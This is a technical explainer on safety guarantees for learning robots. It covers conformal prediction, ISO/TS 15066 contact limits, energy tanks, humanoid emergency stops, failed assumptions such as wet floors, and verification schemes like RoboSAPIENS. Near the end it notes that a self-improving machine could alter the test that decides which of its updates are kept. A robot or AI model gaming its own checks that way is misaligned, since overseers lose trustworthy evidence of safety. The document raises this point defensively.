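*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a limit on the next one, with no model of why the errors occur. Suppose a courier robot should stop at a marked spot outside each customer's door. The engineer records how far it stopped from the spot on n deliveries, sorts the distances, and takes as the limit the one in position

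k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted probability of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 deliveries and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest distance is 12 centimetres, the robot will stop within 12 centimetres on the next delivery with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof requires the 100 deliveries, including the next one, to be *exchangeable*, which means that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The newest error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The method works equally well for a neural network and a hand-written controller.

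The 95% guarantee from 99 deliveries is weaker than a confidence limit, because the 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 deliveries that the engineer might have recorded. For one particular set, the true probability typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. The limit also does not make the robot any better at parking. If the robot's errors are large, the limit is valid but useless.

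An update breaks exchangeability because the old errors came from a different policy, so the engineer needs a new set of deliveries. A change in the robot's surroundings also breaks exchangeability. Statisticians have developed two main responses to such distribution shifts.

The first is to weight the old errors. Suppose 20% of the recorded deliveries were on wet floors, but 60% at a new site will be. Each wet delivery then gets a weight of 3 and each dry one a weight of 0.5, so that the weighted record has the same proportion of wet deliveries as the new site. This works only if the engineer knows both proportions and the robot parks as accurately on wet floors at the new site as it did on wet floors before. Weighting cannot help if the record contains no wet deliveries.

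Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed the second response, *adaptive conformal inference*, in 2021. It adjusts α after every delivery:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast αₜ changes. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next limit, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If αₜ drops below zero, the method sets no limit, so the next delivery can't count as a miss.

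This last rule keeps αₜ within a fixed range, whatever happens to the robot. Too many misses would push αₜ out of the range, so over T deliveries the share of misses must stay within about 0.96/(0.01T) of the intended 5%. That margin is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 deliveries and about one point after 10,000. The bound holds without assumptions about the floors, the customers or the updates. Like the adaptive motor controller's limit, it holds because the adjustment rule keeps a quantity bounded.

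The guarantee holds over the long run, however, not for any particular delivery. If αₜ starts at 5%, the robot can miss six times in a row before αₜ falls below zero. After that, the method keeps its guarantee only by making predictions that rule nothing out, and the engineer has to decide what the robot should do in the meantime, such as stop or call for help.

### How DARPA's programme measured retention and transfer

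Researchers on lifelong learning have mostly measured performance after the fact. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* describes how DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme did this. The evaluators put each system through repeated "lifetimes", each a sequence of new and recurring tasks, and tested it along the way.

Retention compares a system's performance on a task just after learning it with its performance after learning other things. If a robot's success rate on boxes falls from 90% to 84% after it learns bottles, it has lost six percentage points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps with a task the system has not yet practised, and backward transfer measures how much later learning improves performance on an old one. Other measures compare the lifelong learner's final performance, and the amount of practice it needed,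 with those of a specialist trained on a single task.

The programme applied the measures to five systems, all of which ran in simulators or games. They searched rooms, flew drones, drove cars and motorcycles, explored an open world and played the strategy game StarCraft 2. The main finding was that improving one measure often worsened another. Systems faced the familiar trade-off between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones, and another between learning from few examples and learning robustly. A single score would have hidden both trade-offs, which supports the programme's decision to use several measures.

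The measures describe the lifetimes that the evaluators ran, and an average over those lifetimes does not limit how poorly a robot can perform in the next one. Suppose a robot knows ten tasks, and an update improves nine of them by three percentage points and lowers the tenth by 27. The average change is zero, so the robot appears to have forgotten nothing. If the tenth task is handing medicine to patients, the average hides a loss that matters to the hospital.

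An engineer could turn such a measurement into a bound by treating each lifetime as one trial. If no task lost more than ten points in any of 59 independent lifetimes, the engineer could be 95% confident that the same would hold in at least 95% of similar lifetimes. Running 59 lifetimes is feasible in a simulator. With real robots that each work for ten years, the test would require 59 robots and a decade, and by then the manufacturer would probably have stopped making that model.

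## Limits built into the body and the workspace

Engineers can limit what a learning robot can do through the design of its body and surroundings, without knowing anything about its policy. After every policy update, the test results behind the performance bound may no longer hold, but the maximum torque of the robot's motors stays the same.

If an arm's shoulder motor can produce at most 20 newton-metres, it can push steadily with at most 40 newtons half a metre from the joint, whatever the policy commands. A low top speed and light links reduce the arm's momentum in a collision. In a compliant arm, a spring between motor and link lets the link give way before the motor has time to react. A steel block bolted to a joint limits where the arm can reach, and a fence keeps people out of the area it can still reach. All of these measures also limit the arm's useful work; for example, a motor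 too weak to injure anyone is usually too weak to lift a crate.

A torque or speed limit stored as a software setting belongs in this group only if the learning program cannot change it. Otherwise, a learning update could raise the limit.

### Safety-rated stops

If the motors are strong enough to injure someone, engineers can add a stop with its own sensor. One common sensor is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. When somebody interrupts a beam, a separate safety controller cuts the power to the motors.

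Such a stop is *safety-rated* if engineers have shown that it will rarely fail when needed. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a Siemens design with an emergency-stop button, a safety controller and two power switches, either of which can cut the power alone. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of operation. The calculation doesn't include the learned policy, because an ordinary arm without power comes to rest whatever policy it was running.

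People keep moving while the machine stops, so the curtain has to be far enough away. The standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance at

S = K·T + C

The minimum distance between a light curtain and a robot arm is a person's walking speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second, multiplied by the total stopping time, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. An arm that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 0.48 metres plus that allowance.

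### How fast an arm may hit a hand

Collaborative robots work beside people, often without a fence, so the arm has to be harmless even when it touches someone. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, calls this mode "power and force limiting". Its limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. They are based mainly on the forces and pressures at which volunteers began to feel pain.

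ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else. In *transient* contact, the body part is free to recoil, and the permitted force is at least twice as high.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. A robot with effective mass mᴿ moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass mᴴ, which is at rest. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k:

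1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is mᴿv/(mᴿ + mᴴ).
2. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where μ = mᴿmᴴ/(mᴿ + mᴴ) is the *reduced mass*.
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

Whether the robot bounces off afterwards makes no difference, because the force peaks when the spring is most compressed.

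Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, apply the formula to the back of a hand, for which ISO/TS 15066 gives F = 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and k = 75,000 newtons per metre. A clamped hand can't recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass and μ equals mᴿ. ISO estimates mᴿ as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload. The moving parts of the UR10e, a collaborative arm, weigh about 30 kilograms, so without a payload mᴿ is 15 kilograms and

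v = 140/√(15 × 75,000) = 0.13 m/s

The table adds a payload and compares a clamped hand with a free one. For the free hand, F is 280 newtons and the effective mass is 0.6 kilograms.

| Payload | Highest speed, clamped hand | Highest speed, free hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| 5 kg | 0.11 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.10 m/s | 1.34 m/s |

A payload of 10 kilograms lowers the permitted speed by almost a quarter when a person's hand is clamped. When the hand is free to move, the payload hardly matters, because the robot's arm is already much heavier than the hand. Clamping makes a far larger difference than the payload, about a factor of ten. A robot that learns to work closer to the table may therefore need a much lower speed limit, even if it carries the same objects. Unless the layout rules out clamping, the engineer should assume a clamped hand and the heaviest object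 the robot could pick up.

### Where the formula fails

Svarny and colleagues tested the formula with 934 measured impacts. They drove two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force sensor at different places and speeds. For the UR10e at 0.2 metres per second, the formula predicts 212 newtons everywhere. The model they fitted to the measurements gives about 400 newtons close to the base and low down, but only about 140 newtons at the far upper end of the tested area. An engineer who relied on the formula would make the robot unnecessarily slow in some places and dangerous in others.

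How the robot reacts to a collision also matters. The UR10e bounced back after every impact analysed, so it never clamped the sensor. If the higher limit for transient contact applies, it could safely move at 0.36 metres per second at one of the better positions. The KUKA kept pressing for longer. Reducing the external torque allowed at its joints from 30 to 10 newton-metres lowered the peak force by only about 5%, presumably because most of the peak comes from the moving arm's momentum. A torque limit therefore limits the force of a sustained push better than the force of an impact.

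An arm that moves gently enough to be safe on its own can still be dangerous when it holds a knife. The permitted force is the permitted pressure times the contact area, and the tabulated forces usually assume an area of at most one square centimetre. If the limit of 140 newtons applies to a full square centimetre, a blade that touches a hundredth of that area may press with at most 1.4 newtons. With the same stiffness, the highest permitted speed drops from 0.13 metres per second to 1.3 millimetres per second. Even this figure is doubtful, because the model treats flesh as a spring and doesn't account for cutting. The practical answer is to cover the blade or keep people away from it.

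ISO's 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, reflects this dependence on the tool and the task. According to Zanella and colleagues' review, Part 2 adopts the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, but only an application can now count as collaborative, not a robot by itself. An arm that is safe when it hands over sponges may be unsafe when it learns to hand over scissors.

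The numerical limits may also change. ISO/TS 15066 states that its values should evolve, and Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has calculated new limits for all 29 body parts from tests on more than 100 people.

### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* limits the work a controller can do instead of the arm's speed. The tank is an account kept in software, which starts with a fixed number of joules. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, update the balance e at every control step k:

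eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − max(0, wₖ·(qₖ₊₁ − qₖ))

Here w stands for the motor torques and q for the joint angles, so the product, summed over the joints, is the work the motors did during the step. A motor that applies 10 newton-metres while its joint turns by 0.1 radians uses 1 joule of the energy allowance. Braking adds nothing back. When the allowance is almost used up, the program sets all motor torques to zero.

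The policy can therefore do no more work than the initial energy balance allows, apart from a possible small overshoot in the last step. Tracking the energy requires only the torques and joint angles, so the method works with any policy, including one that is still learning. The limit also makes the robot passive (unable to keep supplying energy), so the robot remains stable in contact with any passive object, even one its designers never modelled.

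The 2023 paper tests the idea only in simulation. In one test, a learner had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Without a tank, it sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy during training as it did with one. Both versions reached about the same final reward, but the one with the tank learned more slowly.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, tested a different kind of tank on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to find its way out of a maze by touch, and its policy chose the direction of each movement and the stiffness of the virtual springs that pulled the arm along. The tank held 6 joules and released at most 0.5 watts. When the tank was empty, the policy could not make the springs any stiffer, but the motors stayed on.

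The researchers compared a policy trained without energy limits with three trained under various limits. They ran each policy three times on the real arm, with the tank active every time. The policies trained with limits succeeded in all nine runs, while the other failed once, when it pressed too hard at a turn in the maze. Three runs per policy are too few to rank them, since a policy that fails a third of the time would still pass all three runs 30% of the time. But the failure shows that a robot can stay within its energy limits and still exert too much force.

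An energy tank large enough for useful work is usually too large to guarantee a harmless collision. In the calculation for the clamped hand, 140 newtons corresponds to F²/(2k), or 0.13 joules. The tank in the maze held about 46 times as much. A tank holding only 0.13 joules could lift one kilogram by just 1.3 centimetres. A power limit helps by slowing the build-up of energy, but it can also make the task harder. In simulation, the policy trained with both an energy and a power limit completed an average of 62 out of 100 runs, compared with 100 for the policy trained without either.

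Passivity does not guarantee safety, because a passive robot can store a large but finite amount of energy and release it all at once, as a drawn crossbow can. Zanella and colleagues' 2026 review gives this reason for calling the idea that passivity equals safety a misconception. Some researchers expect more from passivity than it can provide. For example, *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) claims that passivity prevents high-impact forces.

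Experiments with real hardware support this criticism. In *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), a robot with energy in its tank applied a sudden increase in stiffness immediately, which made it move fast. When the tank was empty, the controller switched the spring on and off at high frequency. The paper also warns that energy stored over a long task could cause violent motion later. The 2023 rule avoids this buildup because braking never adds energy to the account. But walking requires a continuous supply of energy, so the rule would eventually cut a legged robot's motors in mid-stride.

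### Stopping a humanoid

A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, so the usual assumption in machine safety, that a machine without power is harmless, does not hold for it. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. The humanoid's safe state is standing still and upright, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Even a fixed arm can be dangerous without power, because it may keep a hand trapped if its brakes lock at the wrong moment.

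Ding and colleagues studied the problem with a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a command by radio, and the robot's own balancing software brought it to a standstill. Engineers can use established methods to assess every component involved up to the sending of the command. The balancing software replaced the two power switches of the Siemens design, and nobody has determined how often it fails. The researchers therefore don't claim that the complete system meets the highest safety ratings.

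The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the longest total response time at about 1.1 seconds, based on a measured radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds. The system treats the connection as lost only when the delay exceeds 192 milliseconds, so the total could reach almost 1.3 seconds. In 1.1 seconds, a person walks 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

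A walking robot can't reliably shorten its stopping distance by braking harder, because a sudden halt can topple it. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. The safe distance therefore depends on the slowest stop at any point in its stride.

Ding and colleagues also interrupted the communication link in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is only 78%. They have not yet published a full set of stopping distances or reliability figures.

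No international standard covers this problem yet. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks leave out the hazards of machines that must balance actively. ISO is preparing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which was a committee draft by June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, a trade site's overview, claims China has a complete national standard for humanoids, but describes it as certifying the robot's intelligence, which doesn't by itself settle how the robot should stop.

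Researchers have begun to define a safe stop more precisely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the target of such a stop a *minimum risk condition*, usually a stable posture. The *safe-stoppable envelope* is the set of states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably reach that condition, and it closely resembles the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture. A learned monitor estimates whether the robot is still inside the envelope.

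*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a plan for states outside the envelope. When the stop command arrives, a learned monitor determines whether the robot should try to stay upright or fall in a controlled way. In simulation, the stop policy brought a G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements held out of training. At that failure rate, a factory robot making one emergency stop a week would fail to stop upright about twice a year.

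The monitor was stricter than the stop policy required. It approved only 3.89% of the states from which stopping would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If these rates refer to the same starting states, the monitor must have rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. Each of those rejections would send the robot to the ground unnecessarily, which is a serious problem if somebody is standing beside it.

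The stop policy and the monitor do not depend on the robot's current task, so engineers can train them once for each model of robot and freeze them while the task policy keeps learning. Updating the task policy then does not change the envelope, but it may change how often the robot goes outside it. For example, a humanoid that learns to work faster by leaning further over a conveyor could spend much more of the day in positions where it cannot use its emergency stop.

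## When the robot or its surroundings leave the assumptions

Every bound described so far depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. For example, a proof may show that a robot will stop before a wall if its brakes deliver 2 m/s², but it can't ensure that a particular robot's brakes will do so on a given day. If they don't, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time.

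### The wet floor

The braking robot's safe set contains the states where v²/4 ≤ d. At 2 m/s and 1 metre from the wall, the robot is exactly on the edge of this set, and on a dry floor it stops just short of the wall. Suppose that somebody has mopped the floor and the wheels now grip only well enough for 1 m/s². The robot needs 2 metres to stop. After 1 metre of full braking its speed is

√(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) = 1.4 m/s

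and at that speed it hits the wall, about 0.6 seconds after it began to brake.

A Simplex monitor or a predictive safety filter would not have helped, because both use the same wrong figure for the brakes. All three safeguards would have failed together, even if their results agreed.

A barrier function with c = 1 would have avoided this collision. If the robot cruises at 2 m/s, that filter starts to slow it 3 metres from the wall. By the time the filter commands more than the 1 m/s² of braking that the wet floor allows, the robot has slowed to 1.2 m/s and has almost a metre left, and it needs only about 0.7 metres to stop. The same early braking that makes the robot slower on dry days leaves enough room for an error that nobody had planned for. On ice that allowed only 0.5 m/s², the robot would still crash.

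The robot could also have detected the problem. Under full braking, the calculated margin d − v²/4 should stay constant, but on the wet floor it starts to fall as soon as the brakes come on. If the robot first brakes at zero margin, this warning comes too late. Braking briefly 3 metres from the wall would have given the same warning in time to act on it. For the same reason, Fisac and colleagues' check on the model compares measurements with predictions throughout the flight.

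### Four ways for an assumption to fail

The wet floor is one of several changes that break the assumptions of the same proof. In each row of the table, the robot brakes fully when it calculates that it is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. According to the proof, it will stop in time.

| Cause | Example | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| New surroundings | A wet floor halves the braking | 1.4 m/s |
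| Wear or payload | A load makes the robot half as heavy again, while its motors push no harder | 1.2 m/s |
| Sensing error | The sensor reads 1 metre when the distance is 0.9 metres | 0.6 m/s |
| Software update | A larger vision network reports the wall a tenth of a second later | 0.9 m/s |

Payload is the easiest to handle, because the engineer can assume the heaviest load or have the robot weigh what it carries. Wear usually develops slowly enough to measure. The engineer can also allow for a sensing error of known size by subtracting it from the margin. *Who Improves the Robot?* cites a camera-guided Segway whose barrier functions tolerate measurement errors in this way, as long as they stay within a bound. New surroundings are harder, because the grip can change from one metre of corridor to the next.

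The update in the last row changed only how quickly the filter receives its information, not the policy, the brakes or the filter itself. A spill comes without warning, but the manufacturer knows when an update happens and can test for its effects beforehand.

Causes can also occur together. Gao and colleagues point out that when the task, surroundings and body change at once, it is difficult to identify what the robot must adapt. A loaded robot that stops late on a wet floor might attribute this to its load alone, put the load down and drive on with a wrong estimate of how well it can brake. In the X-15-3 crash, an otherwise harmless oscillation became fatal only in combination with other faults.

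### Fixed limits and learned limits

If an engineer fixes the assumed braking at 2 m/s², the speed limit is too high whenever the floor is wet. Fixing it at 1 m/s² covers the mopped floor but holds the robot to 1.4 m/s at that distance even when the floor is dry, and still doesn't cover ice. The robot could instead learn how much grip it has and adjust the limit, but the safety bound would then depend on a learned estimate that needs its own bound. That second bound also requires assumptions, for instance about how abruptly the grip can change along a corridor, so at some point a person has to choose a number and be prepared to defend it.

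A partial solution is to let the learned estimate tighten the limit but never loosen it beyond a fixed value. An estimate that is too pessimistic then only slows the robot, and one that is too optimistic leaves it with the limit it would have had without learning. However, the robot can no longer enlarge its safe set by learning more about itself, which was the main reason for learning the disturbance range in the quadrotor flights.

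### LILAC+: limits that follow a forecast

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) keeps a safety goal such as "avoid collisions" fixed and lets the concrete limits that serve it change with conditions. Its method, LILAC+, addresses two dangers. A robot may obey a limit that no longer fits the conditions, or it may have the right new limit but too little time to adapt to it.

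The program first estimates the present conditions, which Tomashevskiy calls the *context*, and forecasts them over the next H steps. In his test, a simulated car had to merge onto a highway, and the context was traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. The program then builds three kinds of constraint.

The first kind adjusts ordinary limits to the forecast. If the forecast is for dense traffic, the program requires a longer gap to the car in front and more time before a possible collision.

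The second compares how fast the conditions will change with how fast the car can adapt:

ρ = (speed of adaptation required) / (speed of adaptation achievable)

The required speed is the predicted change in context divided by H. The program estimates the achievable speed from the largest recent change that the car handled without using its fallback. If ρ is greater than 1, conditions may change faster than the car can adapt, so the program tightens the limits. For example, suppose the program expects traffic density, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise from 2 to 8 in the next 30 steps. The car would need to adapt at 0.2 per step. If it has only managed 0.1 per step so far, ρ is 2, and the car becomes more cautious before the traffic arrives.

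The third kind turns a budget for the whole journey into a limit on each step. If B is the remaining budget of safety cost and N the number of steps left, the basic allowance per step is B/N. LILAC+ reduces this when it predicts danger:

τ = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk level, and α and β are weights the engineer chooses. With a budget of 10, 100 steps to go, α, β and R all equal to 1, and ρ equal to 2, the allowance drops from 0.1 to about 0.033. As long as no step uses more than its allowance, the budget cannot run out, because each step takes at most its share of what is left.

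The car may take only actions that satisfy all three kinds of constraint. If an action violates any of them, a fallback rule chooses a permitted one. The table shows averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes in conditions.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. It also kept slightly less clearance on average than the fixed constraints did, which suggests that it was cautious at the right moments rather than keeping further away from everything.

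However, the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the program that detects the context reads it directly from the simulator. For the braking robot, this would be like being told that the floor is wet. A real robot would have to infer this from a reflection or a slipping wheel, and might be wrong.

Tomashevskiy states five conditions under which every action satisfies the safety constraints: the detected and predicted contexts are accurate enough, the constraints express the intended safety requirement, the division of the budget is valid, a safe action or fallback exists, and the environment does not change so abruptly that the forecast becomes useless. Ideally, a method for a changing world would not need to assume the first or the last. LILAC+ makes good use of a forecast, but its guarantee depends on the forecast being accurate enough. The estimate of achievable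 speed has a related weakness, since driving through only gentle changes gives no evidence of how the car would cope with a sharp one.

### Robots that check their own certificate

A more modest aim is for the robot to recognise when its assumptions have failed. Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) proposed this in *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation* for machines that inspect oil platforms, offshore wind turbines and nuclear reactors. They worried that such a robot might learn a flawed model or a risky habit and damage the installation it was inspecting. They therefore wanted it to collect data while it worked and check them against its mission plan, with little human help.

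In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, published the same year, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certify" to mean that the robot assesses whether it "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". This is narrower than the robot approving its own changes, which the word seems to suggest. They do not expect the robot to certify itself again once it has left those bounds, but it should notice the danger and keep the situation from getting worse.

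The design needs two descriptions that the robot's software can use. The *safety model* lists the assumptions and limits from the original certification. The *self model* describes the robot's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, the software can treat it as faulty and rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because the self model must also describe plausible readings.

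Fisher and colleagues describe a drone that must send its status to the operator at least once a second. Its self model defines the antenna as working if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor reports that the drone may no longer meet the requirement. The decision-making program then checks whether the damage affects only reception, in which case the drone still meets the requirement and can continue. It also checks whether the drone has another means of communication. If the drone can neither send through the antenna nor communicate another way, it makes an emergency landing.

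The braking robot's safety model would include the assumption "full braking gives at least 2 m/s²", and the robot would compare this with its actual deceleration whenever it braked. This suits a learning robot because the list of assumptions can stay the same while the policy changes, and only the self model needs revising after an update.

However, the robot can check only the assumptions on its list. Fisher and colleagues criticise existing certification for supposing that engineers can identify a finite, unchanging set of hazards in advance. But their own monitors come from the same certification documents, so any hazard missing from the documents will also be missing from the monitors. The team expected to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would be extremely complex. The paper describes an architecture and reports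 no experiment.

### RoboSAPIENS: verifying each adaptation first

RoboSAPIENS, a three-year European research project that began in January 2024, allows a robot to alter its own software when conditions change, but only after a verification step. Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, start from a standard design for self-adapting software in which a program monitors the system, analyses any anomaly, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. Between planning and execution they add a step called *Legitimate*, which must establish that the changed robot will still do its job and be at least as safe as before.

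A disassembly robot that cannot remove a screw shows how the loop should work:

1. The robot detects the failure from its cameras and force sensors.
2. It analyses earlier attempts to find the likely cause.
3. It plans a change, such as a different tool or more force.
4. It tries the plan on a *digital twin*, a simulation kept in step with the real machine.
5. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out and stores the result.

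The fourth step depends on the twin's accuracy. If the twin has a dry floor and the real floor is wet, the step would approve a plan that works only on a dry one. Larsen and colleagues therefore add a second safeguard, a *trustworthiness checker* next to the robot's controller, which tests at run time whether the assumptions behind the approval hold. Every command from the adaptation program to the robot must pass through it. The checker also covers experiments the robot runs to learn about a change. For instance, a ship may need to zigzag to collect data about its own motion, and the checker should permit this only when the ship has enough open water around it.

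The results so far are less developed than the design. The most concrete come from a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, a press release of January 2026, reports that, after tests on a digital twin, robots changed their strategy mid-process when disruptions altered the risk. The arm works fast while nobody is near. When a person approaches, it slows to a speed that depends on which part of the body it might hit, in line with ISO/TS 15066. The release calls these first findings promising but gives no speeds, forces, error rates or number of trials. It therefore shows that the scheme runs, but offers little evidence of how well it protects people.

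*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) also tests part of the loop, a detector of unfamiliar conditions, on data from two other cases, ship navigation and a service robot in an office. Detection comes before the Legitimate step, so these tests don't show whether that step would reject a dangerous change. In August 2025, the mobile robot from PAL Robotics was due to receive the complete loop but had not yet done so, according to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). CORDIS's *Robotic Safe Adaptation In unprecedented Situations*, the official account of the first 18 months, describes modelling languages and a workflow for engineers, and sets a goal of demonstrations up to technology readiness level 4 (validation in a laboratory).

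The project has begun to measure how good its own checks are. *UAMTERS* (2026) applies *mutation analysis*, in which engineers deliberately put faults into the robot's software and count how many the tests detect. If the tests for a new plan miss half of these faults, passing those tests means little. Because the project's safety depends on a verification step, the number of faults detected is more useful than the number of plans that passed.

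### Checking the whole system again

An update to the policy can invalidate a safeguard even when the safeguard's code stays the same. The Simplex monitor for the braking robot checked ten times a second and switched to the fallback controller when the margin fell to 0.31 metres, which was enough for a policy that drove at up to 2 m/s. If the robot learns to drive at 3 m/s, the margin can fall by 0.46 metres between two checks. In the worst case, the monitor then switches to the fallback controller 0.15 metres too late, and the robot hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. This can happen even if the new policy passed every test of its driving and the monitor works as it did before.

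*Who Improves the Robot?* concludes that after an update, engineers should assess the policy, sensor processing, motor interface, monitor and backup controller together. Some monitors depend on the policy even more closely than this one, because they predict failures from the internal signals of the policy's neural network. An update changes those signals, so the alarm threshold that suited the old network may be wrong for the new one. The survey warns against raising the threshold just because the new version sets off more alarms, as this can hide a real decline in safety.

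The usual remedy in software is to return to the previous version, which may well work if an update has made the policy forget how to avoid obstacles. But it does not undo physical changes such as a worn brake or a wet floor, and under those conditions the old policy is as unproven as the updated one.

The survey also argues that a robot must stop physical experiments when it lacks adequate evidence that any available trial is safe. On a floor of unknown grip, for example, a robot can usually test its brakes at 0.2 m/s, since it would stop within 0.4 metres even if it decelerated at only 0.05 m/s². If it is 0.3 metres from the top of a staircase, it can't justify even that trial, so it should stay where it is and call for help. This rule is sensible for a robot that can safely stand still, but a humanoid in mid-stride has to act, which is one reason to test assumptions while safe options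 remain.

The survey describes a method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) that lets a robot revise its model and keep a proof. The robot starts with several candidate models and eliminates those that contradict its observations. The braking robot might begin with decelerations of 2, 1, and 0.5 m/s², drive slowly enough for the weakest braking, and speed up once a test has ruled out 0.5 m/s². The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is accurate, and none would be if spilled oil reduced the braking to 0.2 m/s².

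Small risks of harm also add up over a robot's working life, just as the risk of a wrong test result does over many updates. A robot that updates itself daily for ten years has 3,650 rounds of learning. Keeping the total risk of harm at or below 1% allows about 2.7 in a million per round, and showing that by testing alone would take about 1.1 million failure-free trials every day. The total must include the risk from rejected trials and from resetting the robot afterwards. Each round's figure must hold for the robot as it is at that point, not for a model of a less worn machine.

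These are recommendations and a synthesis of other people's results, and the survey does not test them on a robot. It mainly covers machines that would improve their own method of learning as well as their skills, and it finds that no published system yet meets its definition of one. Such a machine could also change the test used to decide which updates to keep, so the survey recommends placing the safety requirements and an independent evaluator where the learning program cannot change them.

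### Hot pans and lamp cords

Even if all the assumptions held, a robot could satisfy every bound in the preceding pages and still cause harm. For example, it might put a hot pan on a plastic table while moving slowly, gripping gently, using little energy and placing the pan exactly where planned. The danger comes from the properties of the objects, since the same movement would be harmless with a cold pan or a stone worktop.

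*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples. A robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, and the cord pulls the pitcher off the table even though the arm never comes near it. In another example, a cloth that has wiped up paint may look clean when folded, and the robot then uses it on a pale chair. The robot needs to know what happened to the cloth earlier, and a record marked "cleaned" is not enough if somebody interrupted the rinsing. Tsai and colleagues want the cloth to stay restricted until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean.

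People can express such rules easily in language, so researchers have tried to turn sentences into constraints. A large pre-trained model interprets the scene and derives a rule from it. A second program translates the rule into a region or movement to avoid, and a safety filter enforces this limit. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which one such filter constrained a Franka arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. In a kitchen, the filter also stopped the robot from microwaving a metal cup or leaving an aerosol can on the hob.

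Whether this amounts to a bound depends on the stage. The filter at the end can have the same kind of guarantee as any other barrier function, but the interpretation at the beginning cannot, because nobody has a formula for what counts as dangerous in a kitchen. In 30 physical trials of CORE, a system that derives rules from a four-legged robot's camera images, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

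A rule stated in language can therefore be enforced only as often as the robot understands it correctly, and that rate needs to be measured. Even 30 trials without a misunderstanding would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is above about 90%. A household robot may make a hundred such judgements a day. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still make a mistake about every ten days. Most of these mistakes will probably be harmless, but this error rate does not justify calling the rule a limit.

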